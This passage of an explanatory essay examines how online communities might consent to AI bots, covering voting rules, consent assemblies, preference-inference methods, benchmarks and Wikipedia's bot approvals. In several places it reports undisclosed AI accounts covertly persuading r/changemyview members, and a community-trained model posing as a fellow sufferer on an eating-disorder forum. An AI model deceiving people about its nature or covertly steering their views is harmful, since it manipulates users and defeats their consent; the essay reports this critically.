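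This account comes from the person who wrote the draft, and "known contributor" is a narrow test that can miss someone who reports bugs or translates menus under another name. Support for a ban also came from outside the petition. In a thread on KDE's own forum, *(Sorry to bring up a contentious topic) KDE & AI/LLM policy*, one participant wanted the project to ban AI-generated code, artwork and writing altogether.

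Maintainers have the strongest claim to decide which code they will review, since they do the reviewing. People who only use KDE are affected by the result, so their arguments deserve an answer. But a petition that anyone on the internet can sign does not show what KDE's users want, let alone what its contributors want.

GNOME, another free desktop project, set a clearer boundary by treating every member of the GNOME Foundation as a stakeholder in discussions of a proposed AI policy, but still ended up in a bitter dispute. In *On the AI RFC*, Day (2026), the foundation's interim executive director, recalls suggesting that the project consider the effect on corporate support and consult its partners. Some members thought this put sponsors ahead of volunteers. The proposer eventually retracted the policy, and some volunteers stepped back from the project.

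Day explained that this had been a personal comment, and that the partners' views were meant to inform the decision, not overrule it. That is close to Valentini's distinction between having a vote and having one's interests considered. But Day also worked for the software company Red Hat, and critics suspected its influence, which Day denied. When someone with power over the project asks for an interested party to be consulted, members may doubt that the party is only being consulted.

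### Facebook's 30 percent quorum

In February 2009, Facebook (2009) promised its users an "unprecedented role" in determining its policies. They could comment and vote on proposed changes. The result would bind the company only if more than 30 percent of users took part, and turnout was always far below that.

| Vote | Voters | Users | Result | Facebook's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | Over 600,000 | 200 million | Nearly three quarters for the changes | Adopted them |
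| June 2012 | 342,632 | Over 900 million | 87 percent against | Adopted them |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | Over 1 billion | 88 percent against | Adopted them |

The 2009 figures come from *Facebook to adopt new rules despite vote shortfall* (Ortutay, 2009), and the June 2012 figures from a Facebook statement. The company's vice president for communications reported the result of the final vote in *Our Site Governance Vote* (Schrage, 2012). The changes proposed in that vote included ending users' right to vote on future changes, according to DW's *Facebook in the firing line* (2012). About 300 million people would have had to take part to stop the changes, roughly 450 times as many as did.

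Facebook was right that 589,141 objectors could not speak for a billion people. But some default has to take effect when a vote misses its quorum, and Facebook had made its own proposal the default. If the default had been the old policy, the same low turnout would have protected users from the change. According to eWeek's *Facebook User Policy Vote Ends With a Whimper*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center objected that the threshold and the one-week voting period were hard to meet. Schrage replied that Facebook had told users about the vote by email and in their news feeds.

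A forum that votes on AI should decide beforehand what happens if too few people take part. If the vote is meant to obtain consent, the forum should not deploy the AI without a quorum. However, this rule lets opponents block deployment by not voting. Suppose a forum has 1,000 members and a 30 percent quorum, and 200 members want a bot while 150 do not. If all 350 vote, the quorum is met and the bot is approved. If the opponents don't vote, turnout is only 200 and the bot is rejected. The forum can remove this incentive by replacing the quorum with a minimum number of yes votes, say 150, and still requiring a majority, so that opponents gain nothing by not voting.

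### Unequal turnout and fake accounts

Low turnout can skew a vote because people with strong feelings and time to spare are more likely to take part. The most active members may also think differently from the rest, as they did on r/changemyview. If a forum instead picked 400 members at random and all of them answered, it could estimate the share in favour to within about 5 percentage points, whether it had 10,000 members or 10 million. A poll of 600,000 people who chose to take part could be off by more. In practice, many of the 400 would not reply, which would reintroduce some of the same bias.

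Fake accounts can also decide a close vote. Suppose 200 real members of a forum vote on a bot and reject it by 106 to 94. Thirteen fake votes in favour, one for each account that the Zurich researchers kept running, would approve the bot by 107 to 106. A company that wants access to the forum has a motive to supply fake votes, and language models make it easier to give each account a believable history.

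Communities usually try to prevent cheating by requiring voters to have a certain account age or number of posts. This makes cheating slower and harder, but it also excludes genuine newcomers and people who mostly read. Identity checks work better against duplicate accounts, though many members of a forum about addiction or abuse would rather lose their vote than give their name.

### Three reasons to withhold consent

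Even with an honest vote among the right people, a community needs a rule for combining the answers. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) design one in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* using social choice theory, the mathematical study of group decisions. Each voter ranks the options and marks those she would accept, which must all rank above the ones she rejects. The rule then produces a set of options that have collective consent, which can include all, some or none of them. Somebody chooses from that set later.

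Dong and colleagues give three reasons to exclude an option from the set: too few people accept it, it disproportionately burdens a minority, or a clearly better option exists.

An approval threshold screens out options with too little support by passing only those that at least a fraction α of voters accept. The right α depends on the stakes (90 percent for some decisions, perhaps 40 for others). Dong and colleagues prove that thresholds are the only rules that judge each option independently of the others, treat voters equally, treat equivalent options equally and never penalise an option for gaining acceptance. But a threshold ignores how people object, so it treats 30 members who have mild, unrelated doubts about a bot the same as 30 who agree that it is the worst option.

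The Disapproval Veto Core protects such a united minority. It adapts an idea that the economist Hervé Moulin published in 1981. If there are n voters, a group S with |S| members blocks an option when:

- every member of the group rejects the option;
- the share of all options that every member of the group prefers to it is greater than 1 − |S|/n.

Roughly speaking, the veto core lets a group with 30 percent of the voters block the worst 30 percent of the options, if its members agree on which those are. Moulin showed that any rule giving groups more power than this will sometimes exclude every option. Dong and colleagues add that any rule that protects minorities in a completely polarised vote, and meets a few other basic conditions, must block every option that the veto core blocks. The veto core is also transparent, because each excluded option can be traced to a group that blocked it.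 A forum would be wiser to publish that group's size than its members' usernames.

### A worked vote on a forum bot

Suppose a forum with 100 members has four options: an always-on bot that answers every post, a bot that answers only when a member summons it, a weekly thread where a bot takes questions, and no AI. Seventy members rank the options in that order and accept the first three. The other 30 rank no AI first, then the summoned bot, the weekly thread and the always-on bot, and accept only the first two.

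All three kinds of bot pass a 50 percent threshold. The always-on bot gets 70 percent, although everyone else thinks it is the worst option.

Under the veto core, the 30 can block the always-on bot because they all prefer the other three options, which are 3/4 of the list, and 3/4 is greater than 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. Similarly, the 70 can block "no AI" because 3/4 is greater than 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. This leaves the summoned bot and the weekly thread. A minority of 20 could not have blocked any option, because 3/4 is less than 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. Blocking the always-on bot takes at least 26 members.

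Dong and colleagues also describe the veto core as a game in which voters spend small budgets on blocking options. In this example, blocking an option would cost a dollar and each member would have slightly less than four cents. Thirty members have almost $1.20, which is enough to block one option, but 20 members have less than 80 cents. The 30 also reject the weekly thread, but to get rid of everything they like no better than the thread, they would have to pay to block the always-on bot too, and they cannot afford both.

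The veto core has two weaknesses. It can pass an option that hardly anyone accepts, if the people who reject it disagree about the alternatives. It can also pass an option because more opponents have joined the vote. Suppose 26 of the 100 members block the always-on bot, and then four more opponents join who dislike the weekly thread even more. The newcomers can't join the veto, because they don't prefer all three alternatives to the bot. But they raise the number of voters to 104, so the 26 are now exactly a quarter of the forum, and their veto fails because it needs more than a quarter.

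The Approval-Weighted Veto Core fixes both problems by comparing a group's size with the number of people who accept the option, not with the number of all voters. The group must still reject the option unanimously. It can then block the option if its size divided by the number of accepters is greater than 1 minus the share of options that the whole group prefers to that option. For the always-on bot, 30/70 is about 0.43, greater than 1 − 3/4 = 0.25, so the 30 block it. For the weekly thread, 0.43 is less than 1 − 2/4 = 0.50, so it passes.

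The outcome is the same here, but it would take only 21 opponents to block the always-on bot, rather than 26, and 34 to block the weekly thread, rather than 51. An option can pass only if at least half the voters accept it. New opponents can never help an option pass, because they do not add to the number of voters who accept it.

The remaining reason to withhold consent is that a clearly better option is available. All 100 members accept the summoned bot, so it is hard to justify imposing either of the other bots on the 30 who reject them. Dong and colleagues capture this with the disapproval Smith set, which is found by comparing the options in pairs. A voter counts in favour of one option over another if she accepts only that one, or if she rejects both but prefers it. If she accepts both, she counts for neither. The set contains every option that can reach each of the others through a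 chain of wins or ties. If some options have unanimous acceptance, the set contains only those.

| Option | Accepted by | 50 percent threshold | Veto core (both versions) | Disapproval Smith set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-on bot | 70 | Passes | The 30 block it | Out |
| Summoned bot | 100 | Passes | Passes | In |
| Weekly thread | 70 | Passes | Passes | Out |
| No AI | 30 | Fails | The 70 block it | Out |

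If one of the 70 members decided to accept only the always-on bot, the summoned bot would no longer have unanimous acceptance but would still win every comparison. However, the forum loses some flexibility, because if the summoned bot proved too expensive, members would have to vote again before trying the weekly thread. Dong and colleagues recommend combining the two methods by applying the Smith set to the options left by the approval-weighted core.

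### Whoever writes the ballot sets the minority's power

Suppose the moderators ask members to choose only between the always-on bot and no AI. The 30 now prefer only half of the options to the bot, and 1/2 is less than 0.70, so they can't block it. With two options, a blocking group under the veto core needs more than half the members. The approval-weighted version requires more than a third, so the 30 can't block the bot under that version either.

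A company that helps write the ballot could also add options. If it listed the always-on bot twice, with a blue icon and with a green one, there would be five options. The 30 could block the version they liked less, but the other would pass because they would prefer only 3/5 of the list to it. Under the approval-weighted rule, the company would need to list three versions. Members therefore need some control over the list, such as the right to propose options and merge near-duplicates.

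Leaving "no AI" off the ballot would also weaken the minority. With only the three bots listed, the 30 would prefer 2/3 of the options to the always-on bot, just short of the 0.70 they need to block it. So "no AI" has to be on the list. The 70 can then block it, because the mathematics treats doing nothing as one option among several. That is strange, since a community doesn't need anyone's consent to carry on without a bot. A forum could use the veto core to decide which bots are acceptable and still keep the right to have none.

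Fake accounts are a danger under these rules too. In the four-option vote, a minority of 20 is too small to block the always-on bot, but seven fake accounts casting identical ballots would raise it to 27 out of 107, just over a quarter and enough to block the bot. Even a perfect vote would not entitle the summoned bot to build a profile of a member who refused.

### How the rules performed on real data

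Dong and colleagues tested the rules on five datasets. One came from a project in which people ranked four AI-written answers to an ethical question and could mark any of them as unacceptable. The others covered political elections, priorities for kidney transplants, dilemmas for self-driving cars and artificially generated votes.

The plain veto core often passed options that fewer than half the voters accepted. This happened in all nine political elections and in 52 of the 319 votes on AI answers. In the typical political election, only 4 percent of voters accepted the least popular option it passed. A 50 percent threshold avoided this problem, but in 50 of the votes on AI answers and 37 of the 60 on kidneys, it passed an option that a minority could have blocked under the veto core. The approval-weighted veto core had neither problem in any dataset, and it passed about as many options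 as the threshold did.

In 175 of the votes on AI answers, at least one answer was acceptable to everyone. The threshold and both versions of the veto core still passed other answers in most of those votes, so the principle about clearly better options matters in practice.

None of these people were deciding whether to let an AI system into their own community. For the kidney and driving datasets, the researchers used a model of each person's values to calculate which options that person would accept, instead of asking them directly. The analysis assumes that people vote honestly, and Dong and colleagues leave open how well the rules work when people vote strategically. For example, a member of the 70 who realised that the 30 might block the always-on bot could have good reason to misreport her ranking.

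### Consent assemblies

Voting rules combine the opinions members already have, and most members will know little about what a proposed AI system stores or how often it makes mistakes. Kyi and colleagues propose that a smaller group learn about the system first. Their consent assembly is based on citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people study a public question and make recommendations, as Irish assemblies did on same-sex marriage and abortion.

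An assembly would begin when a company or regulator submitted a written request describing what it wanted to do, why, and the likely effects. In existing citizens' assemblies, organisers typically invite 10,000 to 30,000 people at random. They then hold a lottery among the volunteers, adjusted so the panel matches the population in characteristics such as age, gender and income. Panels usually have 30 to 200 members. Kyi and colleagues would also balance people's attitudes to privacy, and would hold separate assemblies for groups with special concerns. People with a personal or professional interest in the matter could not serve.

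The panel would hear from the company and from independent lawyers, engineers and campaigners, and could question all of them. It would then deliberate with a neutral facilitator, partly in small groups so that quieter members could speak. It could accept the request, reject it or agree on conditions, for example that the company delete the data after a certain time. A panel has an advantage over a fixed ballot because it can negotiate a new option if it dislikes all the existing ones. Kyi and colleagues suggest acting only on recommendations with at least 75 percent support. If the technology or the law changed, a new panel would reconsider the question.

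A small panel can meet a 75 percent threshold by luck. If 70 percent of a community favours a bot and the organisers draw 30 people completely at random, there is about a 28 percent chance that at least 23 of them already favour it, enough to pass before any deliberation. For a panel of 150, the chance is roughly 9 percent. If a panel splits 60 to 40, neither side reaches 75 percent, so organisers would have to set a default in advance. Dong and colleagues suggest that their voting rules could help when a panel still disagrees after deliberating.

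Nobody has tested a consent assembly. Kyi and colleagues developed the idea through "speculative design", which means imagining how a future institution might work, and illustrated it with two invented cases. In one, a panel refuses to let a start-up train an image generator on old photos from several websites. Citizens' assemblies provide encouraging but indirect evidence. In one study that Kyi and colleagues cite, agreement exceeded 90 percent on three quarters of the proposed policies. But most citizens' assemblies advise governments, and it is easier for a group to agree on advice than to agree to give up other people's protection.

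Kyi and colleagues acknowledge that companies might try to manipulate assemblies, and that assemblies could be slow and erode individual choice. They would therefore let people opt out of a panel's decision. Opting out could work for personal data, but not for a bot's presence in a shared space. They also concede that a panel may struggle to give consent as specific as EU law requires, and suggest it could instead set protective defaults for individuals to accept or change.

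### What an assembly would need on a pseudonymous forum

The organisers would need a list to draw names from. Only the platform owner can send messages to a random selection of accounts, so it would have to cooperate even if the proposed AI system were its own. To include people who read without logging in, the owner could show an invitation to a random fraction of visitors.

A forum has no record of its members' ages or incomes, so organisers could not easily match the panel to the membership. They could use what the forum records, such as how long people have been members, how often they post and which topics they visit. They could also ask volunteers about themselves, but could not check the answers.

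Whoever runs the panel would need to ensure that each seat goes to a different real person. A short video call with an outside organisation could confirm this without revealing anyone's identity to the moderators or the company. Members hiding from an abusive partner might still refuse the call, so the panel would need another way to hear from them, such as anonymous written evidence. Paying panel members raises a similar problem because a bank transfer usually reveals a name.

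Kyi and colleagues suggest meeting online to reduce costs, possibly with an AI moderator. An AI moderator would be a poor choice for a panel deciding whether to admit AI to its forum, since members who distrust AI would have to argue their case through it. Holding the discussions by text would suit people who never speak to other members aloud, and would let those in different time zones take part.

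Whoever organises the panel also chooses the experts and writes the briefing, so neither the deployer nor the moderators should run it alone. For a forum with a few hundred members, hiring an independent organiser would probably cost more than the decision is worth. Fifteen randomly chosen members could instead question the deployer over a weekend, publish what they learned and let the whole forum vote on the options they worked out.

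## How do alignment researchers find out what a community wants?

Most alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as people intend, either infer a group's preferences from what its members already do or ask a sample of people directly. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, draws a similar distinction between inference and elicitation. Few alignment researchers use randomly chosen panels that can question a deployer about a proposed bot.

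Researchers can quickly infer what a community wants because forums record millions of votes and replies. Asking members takes longer, but they then know that someone wants their opinion, and they can raise points that no vote would reveal.

### Inferring preferences from accepted replies

Developers usually teach a language model which replies people prefer by showing people pairs of replies and training the model on their choices. Few online communities have the money or volunteers for this, and on a forum about eating disorders the work might distress whoever did it. Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, propose using an acceptance signal instead, meaning evidence of a community's norms taken from what it upvotes, answers or leaves standing. Their method has five steps:

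1. Collect replies that the community has accepted, along with the posts they answered.
2. Turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
3. For a new post, find the most similar old posts (150 in the main tests) and take the accepted replies to them.
4. Measure how densely those accepted replies cluster around each candidate reply to the new post.
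5. Pair a candidate from a dense region with one from a sparser region, treat the first as preferred, and train the model on many such pairs.

The density estimate in the fourth step is

log p(x | h, c) ∝ log [ (1/|B(h)|) · Σ K(x, xⱼ) ]

where x is the candidate reply's embedding, h is the new post and c is the community. B(h) is the set of similar old posts, and the sum runs over the accepted replies xⱼ to them. The kernel K is close to 1 when two replies are near each other and falls towards 0 as they move apart. In its standard form, K = exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the replies and σ sets how quickly the value falls. If σ is 1, an accepted reply at a distance of 0.5 adds 0.88 to the sum, while one at a distance of 2 adds only 0.14. A candidate therefore scores well if it resembles many replies that the community accepted in similar situations.

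The last step uses direct preference optimisation, a common training method that makes the preferred reply in each pair more likely relative to the other.

Gerard and Volkova first tested the density measure on pairs of Reddit replies in which voters had scored one higher than the other. They name five test subreddits (r/changemyview, r/AskCulinary, r/AskHistorians, r/legaladvice and r/explainlikeimfive) but report results for seven, only three of which are on that list. The table shows how often each method picked the reply that voters preferred. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

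| Subreddit | Density, without using votes | Model trained on votes |
|---|---|---|
| r/AskHistorians | 72% | 74% |
| r/AskHR | 71% | 75% |
| r/AskScienceFiction | 65% | 72% |
| r/AskSocialScience | 64% | 80% |
| r/changemyview | 61% | 68% |
| r/AskBaking | 60% | 65% |
| r/AskCulinary | 57% | 72% |

Density did better when voters agreed more strongly. It did worse in all seven subreddits when the researchers compared a candidate reply with replies from the whole forum instead of only replies to similar posts.

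In this test, the pool of "accepted" replies included both the winners and the losers of the training pairs, so the method measured how typical a reply was. Typical replies tended to get more votes, which is useful to know. But the method could also teach a model to avoid a reply that corrects a mistake everyone else on the forum makes, because few replies in the pool may resemble it.

Gerard and Volkova then trained models for communities where nobody had labelled any preferences. These were eating disorder support groups on Reddit, Twitter and specialist forums, and Russian-language groups on the social network VKontakte that document a conflict. Three commercial language models judged which replies were more relevant and sounded more authentic. The density-trained model beat an ordinary chatbot in 72 to 81 percent of comparisons, but it beat a model trained only to imitate the community's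 text in only 54 to 58 percent. On a sample of 200 examples, the AI judges matched the majority of human experts 78 percent of the time.

The method can fail badly when no candidate resembles anything the community has accepted. In one example from an eating disorder community, someone defended buying a weight-loss drug from compounding pharmacies. The real reply warned that nobody could guarantee the drug's safety. Of two machine-written candidates, the method selected one that explained how a keto diet burns fat, which was irrelevant and unsuitable for people with eating disorders.

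Gerard and Volkova do not claim that their method gives anyone permission to deploy a bot. They write that "behavioral acceptance should not be treated as normative endorsement or consent", because power, software and moderation all influence what a community accepts. Without governance, community consent and a way to seek redress, they would use the method only for analysis.

### How well do models read communities?

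Two recent benchmarks suggest that language models often misjudge what communities like. The first, *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), uses 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits about games, science, politics, advice and general questions. Half came from the top 5 percent of their subreddit by score and half from the bottom 70 percent, and models had to tell the two groups apart.

The researchers measured success by the chance that a model ranks a random high-scoring comment above a random low-scoring one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The best result was 0.74, from small models, each trained on one community. A single model of the same type trained on all 15 communities reached 0.73. The best large language model using instructions alone reached 0.62, even when given a description of the subreddit and the text the comment replied to. Ranking comments by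 how inoffensive they were did slightly worse than guessing.

With plain instructions, the large models missed more than 80 percent of the comments that communities had valued. More elaborate prompts cut this by nearly 30 percentage points. Goyal and colleagues read 150 of one model's mistakes and found that it often rejected short jokes, swearing and references that only regulars would understand. It also approved comments that sounded authoritative but did not meet the standards of expert forums such as r/AskHistorians. An AI moderator that made these mistakes would tend to favour long, polite comments, even on forums whose members prefer jokes.

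Lin and Wei (2026), in *CommunityBench*, cover many more communities in less depth. Their benchmark has 12,149 test items from 6,919 Reddit communities. They gave 17 models a profile of each community, which another model had written from its popular posts and comments, and set four tasks:

- choose the reply that the community preferred;
- predict how its support was divided among the replies;
- write a reply that fits the community;
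- identify the community from its pattern of preferences.

The best model chose the preferred reply 40 percent of the time, compared with roughly 25 percent for guessing among about four options. Predicting how support was divided was harder still. GPT-4o identified the right community 84 percent of the time, but it did nearly as well when the researchers hid the preferences, so it was mostly recognising topics. Models were also less accurate on small communities than on popular ones.

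Both benchmarks tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But part of the difficulty comes from the votes. Reddit publishes only a comment's net score, so a comment with 10 upvotes and 5 downvotes looks the same as one with 100 and 95, even though the first attracted little attention and the second divided the forum. The net score therefore doesn't show whether a community agrees, and Lin and Wei had to estimate the underlying votes from other data. Goyal and colleagues add that early comments get more exposure and that people follow the votes they see. The comments they used also date from 2016 and 2017, and a forum's tastes can change in nine years.

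### Asking people to write the rules

The best-known attempt to ask the public is *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles for choosing between responses. The researchers asked 1,002 American adults to help write one. The sample matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but left out people who knew nothing about generative AI.

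Participants used Polis, a website where people propose statements and vote on each other's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and irrelevant statements, which left 275. They then grouped participants by how they had voted and scored each statement by its group-aware consensus:

GAC(s) = Π P(agree | g, s)

This means estimating the probability that a random member of each group agrees with a statement, then multiplying these probabilities. The voting produced two groups. If 95 percent of one group and 60 percent of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.57. If 86 percent of both agree, it scores 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would enter the constitution. If the first group contained two thirds of the participants, the rejected statement would have had 83 percent support overall.

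*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls this process a kind of majority rule. That description is only partly fair, because a majority would fail without support in the other group. But a minority too small or scattered to form its own group doesn't have this protection.

The researchers made several choices without the public. They set the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own, which made the two easier to compare. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a constitution alone could not give a model the means to do it. They also merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions.

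About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public one emphasized objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The models were about equally good at mathematics and language, but the model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, that model explained the evidence, while the other refused to answer. The researchers had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) pointed out that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows a particular principle.

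STELA involved far fewer people but gave them time to explain their views. Bergman and colleagues held eight 90-minute focus groups in 2022 and 2023 with 44 people from four groups in the United States: women, Latino people, African Americans and Southeast Asians. Participants discussed chatbot conversations chosen for being neither clearly harmless nor clearly offensive. In one, a chatbot told a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia that five years in industry had made them ineligible for a scholarship. One participant would have preferred the chatbot to say that it couldn't tell whether the engineer was eligible and to suggest someone who could.

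The researchers turned these comments into 38 rules and compared them with the published rules for three companies' models. Between 30 and 73 percent of each company's rules were about avoiding harm, compared with 11 percent of STELA's. About a fifth of STELA's rules were about impartiality, which two of the companies' lists did not cover. These proportions partly reflect the researchers' decision to have people discuss conversations about sensitive subjects.

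These groups are not communities in the way a subreddit is. Twelve Southeast Asian participants can describe how a chatbot might insult them, but nobody chose them to speak for anyone else. Bergman and colleagues also warn that participation can be extractive when developers use a community's help to improve their products and give little back.

In a later project, *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide about its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Respondents largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI changed it in response to some of the disagreements. In a subsequent study, OpenAI had participants rate six criteria for a good response from −10 to 10 and add their own. Participants didn't see each other's additions, so they couldn't support them as people can support each other's statements on Polis. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*,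 OpenAI says it is still investing in collective alignment.

Recruiting survey participants online can bias the results in favour of AI. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* reports that some grant recipients found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more supportive of how models behaved.

Other researchers doubt that one document can serve everyone. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes marking each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined, and continuing to revise the document. This would help a forum, where a single rule about sarcasm might hide a long-running argument. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) would let each community decide how video game characters based on it should talk. Bankers who disliked the general banker character could form a separate group, "bankers for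 Bitcoin", and write their own. A game can include both characters, but forum members who dislike their forum's only bot cannot avoid it by designing another.

### Designing a bot together on Discord

In *Botender*, Kuo, Seering and colleagues (2026) built a system that lets members of a Discord community design a bot together within their server, without writing code. A member proposes a task by describing when the bot should act and what it should do. For example, one group of friends told their bot to respond to angry messages like an old-time cowboy calming a horse.

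The software then generates test cases that show how the bot would behave. It looks for ambiguous or overly narrow wording and for effects that might harm the community, such as discouraging newcomers. If a proposal tells the bot to warn people about "inappropriate language", for example, one model flags the phrase as ambiguous and another writes a message that tests it, perhaps one in which a member swears at their own broken laptop. The bot responds, a third model checks whether the result illustrates the problem, and a fourth selects the five most useful cases.

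Members mark each of the bot's replies as good or bad. When their marks differ, they can see a disagreement that the proposal's wording had hidden. They can discuss it in a linked Discord thread, edit the proposal and test it again. Members must judge at least one saved case before they can vote on a proposal, so that they have seen some of the bot's behaviour. Once at least three members have voted for a proposal, anyone taking part can switch it on.

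In a separate test with 90 people recruited online, most found these cases more revealing than ordinary test cases. Kuo and colleagues then tried the whole system for five days on six servers with between 5 and 429 members. The 31 participants made 137 proposals, saved 800 test cases and deployed 69 tasks. They made 59 percent of their edits in response to specific cases. One group hesitated to approve a "gaslighting" bot after seeing how dismissive its replies were. Another approved a task that mentioned religion because the cases reassured members who had worried about it.

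The researchers paid each participant $100, required everyone to work on at least one proposal a day, and asked each group to deploy at least three tasks. These conditions guaranteed some activity, but the groups deployed almost four times as many tasks as required, and all but one participant wanted to keep using the system.

It is less clear whom the participants represented. All five members of the smallest server took part, so its bot was a joint project. On the largest server, a student club that organises hackathons, six of the 429 members took part, and three votes were enough to change how the bot behaved towards everyone. A server can raise that threshold, but only its administrators can install Botender, and they decide who else may use it. The one participant who did not want to continue was an administrator who wanted to remove tasks without needing other people's votes.

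### What an accurate model can leave out

There would be several reasons to doubt a deployer's claim that its bot does exactly what a forum's community wants, even if a future model could predict the forum's votes almost perfectly.

People who have left a forum no longer vote there. If a support group's regulars are unkind to newcomers, the newcomers who mind will leave, and the voting record will increasingly suggest that everyone likes the group's tone. Gerard and Volkova note that a bot trained on a community's acceptance signal also affects silent readers, who contribute nothing to that signal.

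Moderators' decisions shape the record too. A model trained on the surviving replies will treat whatever moderators removed as rejected by the community. On r/changemyview, when comments were reported for not challenging the original post, moderators removed far more of them than members expected. The surviving comments there may reflect the moderators' standards more than the members'. Goyal and colleagues left out deleted comments and comments by banned users, so even the low-scoring half of their data had passed moderation.

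Members who post often have more influence because density is calculated from the number of replies, not the number of people. If ten members write 100 replies each and 500 members write one each, the ten supply two thirds of the data. A researcher could give each author equal weight, but that would not add the views of people who only read.

The record of what members upvote may also include AI-written text. The Zurich accounts won deltas on r/changemyview for months before the moderators learned of them, so a dataset of successful replies from that period could have included theirs. A bot trained to write typical replies could make this worse, because any replies that members upvote would join the record, and the next version would learn its predecessor's style as though it were the members' own. Using data from before chatbots existed would prevent this, but that data would include some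 people who have since left and omit newer members. Gerard and Volkova warn that coordinated groups can also distort the record by voting together.

Better data could reduce these problems, but the members still would not have agreed to be modelled. Someone who upvotes a kind reply is thanking a stranger or helping other people find it. Consent covers only what people understand themselves to be doing, so the upvote is not consent to help a company imitate the community. Some fixes would make the lack of consent worse. Restoring deleted posts might give a fuller picture of a forum, but many members deleted their posts because they did not want anyone to read them.

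### Communities that are hard to survey safely

The best argument for inferring a community's preferences is that researchers can include people they cannot safely ask. Gerard and Volkova argue that labelling replies about eating disorders could retraumatise members, and that outsiders might misunderstand the replies. Members of a group that documents a war could also be in danger if their survey answers leaked. If researchers study only communities that can safely answer surveys, AI systems may work worst for the people who most need care.

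Ranking hundreds of replies about bingeing could well harm someone who is recovering, which is a good reason to study recovery communities through public posts, with safeguards. But it does not excuse a deployer from asking members whether they want a bot in their support group, because that question is short and need not include any upsetting material.

Researchers can also make harder conversations safer. Bergman and colleagues discussed racist and sexist stereotypes with people from the groups those stereotypes target. They kept participants anonymous, toned down the worst examples, gave content warnings and let people skip questions or leave. A similar approach might work with former members of an eating disorder forum or volunteers who feel well enough, although these participants may not speak for someone in crisis.

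Inferring what a community wants can also endanger the people the method is meant to protect. The judges rewarded replies for sounding like authentic members. In one example, the density-trained model wrote "I'm proud of you" to someone who was about to binge, though a program cannot be proud of anyone. As such a model improves, members will find it harder to tell that they are not talking to someone who has been through the same thing. A company that sells diet products could use the same method to make its accounts blend in.

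Many communities that are hard to survey are also small, and evidence from CommunityBench suggests that models understand small communities least. Gerard and Volkova recommend direct human supervision for small or polarised communities and those with harmful norms. They also recommend consulting the people concerned before deploying a bot on a mental health forum. A deployer who thinks it is too dangerous to ask even a few volunteers about a bot should be at least as worried about releasing the bot to everyone.

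### Is the bot wanted at all?

All of these methods are designed to find out how an AI system should behave, and none of them first asks whether people want one. Members of a community might agree on how a system should behave and still oppose deploying it. Density-guided training compares possible replies. Huang and colleagues asked for principles for a chatbot that was going to exist anyway. Members of the Discord servers could reject any task, but an administrator had already installed the bot.

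The r/changemyview experiment shows that members can accept an AI's arguments without agreeing to its presence. Posters awarded deltas, the forum's signal of acceptance, to the AI replies several times as often as to human ones. By that measure, the AI accounts were among the forum's best contributors. But the forum banned undisclosed AI, and members were outraged when they learned what the accounts were. They had judged the arguments without knowing who wrote them, so their deltas were not evidence of whether they wanted to debate with machines.

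Votes on a clearly labelled bot's answers would be somewhat better evidence, because members would know what they were voting on. But a member who upvotes the bot's answer about tax forms may mean only that the answer was right, and might still prefer a forum where people answer each other.

A deployer therefore has to ask separately whether members want a bot at all, and "no bot" has to be one of the answers. Members should see how the bot behaves before the question is settled, since many of their answers will depend on that. Someone might welcome a bot that speaks only when summoned but reject one that answers every post. Using Botender's test cases, a deployer could show a random sample of members, including some who only read, how the bot would handle twenty real situations, half of them chosen because it handles them badly. The deployer could then ask whether they want the bot, and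 discuss its tone only if they do.

Before asking members for consent, a deployer can use a model trained on the forum's history to predict whether they would like a bot's replies. A prediction that they would dislike most of the replies is a reason not to propose the bot. If the model predicts that they would like them, the deployer has a better proposal to make, though members may still turn it down.

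## Can permission be limited, withdrawn or overridden?

A community that wants a bot can agree to one task for one month and then decide again. The English Wikipedia's volunteers have the best-developed system for this. They have allowed bots since 2002, and bots now archive old discussions, undo vandalism and do other tedious work.

### How Wikipedia approves a bot

Wikipedia's bot policy requires a separate approval for each task. The usual steps are:

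1. The operator posts a public request that states exactly what the bot will do, how often it will run and whether a person will supervise it. The request links to discussions in which other editors supported the task.
2. Editors ask questions. The operator often has to notify the groups whose pages the bot would change, because agreements that a few people reach on a quiet page tend to cause trouble later.
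3. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, made up of volunteers who have run bots, usually allows a short trial. The operator checks the bot's edits and repairs its mistakes.
4. The group approves the task, extends the trial or declines. It can skip the trial for simple, uncontroversial tasks.
5. The operator runs the bot from a labelled account, answers questions about it and remains responsible for any damage.
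6. Editors can ask for a re-examination, which may lead to new conditions or the loss of approval. Administrators can block a bot that does anything outside its approved task.

A trial does not become an approval if nobody reports on it. In March 2024, for example, a reviewer gave CopyPatrolBot a 30-day trial and asked its operator to report back. Seven weeks later the reviewer was still asking for the operator's input, according to the request page, *Bots/Requests for approval/CopyPatrolBot* (2024).

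A bot needs other editors' support, and it must also be harmless and useful. The policy normally forbids unsupervised bots from correcting spelling, since a program may "correct" a deliberate misspelling in a quotation. If a bot needs an administrator's powers, such as the power to delete pages, editors first discuss whether they want the task done, and the group then checks whether the software works.

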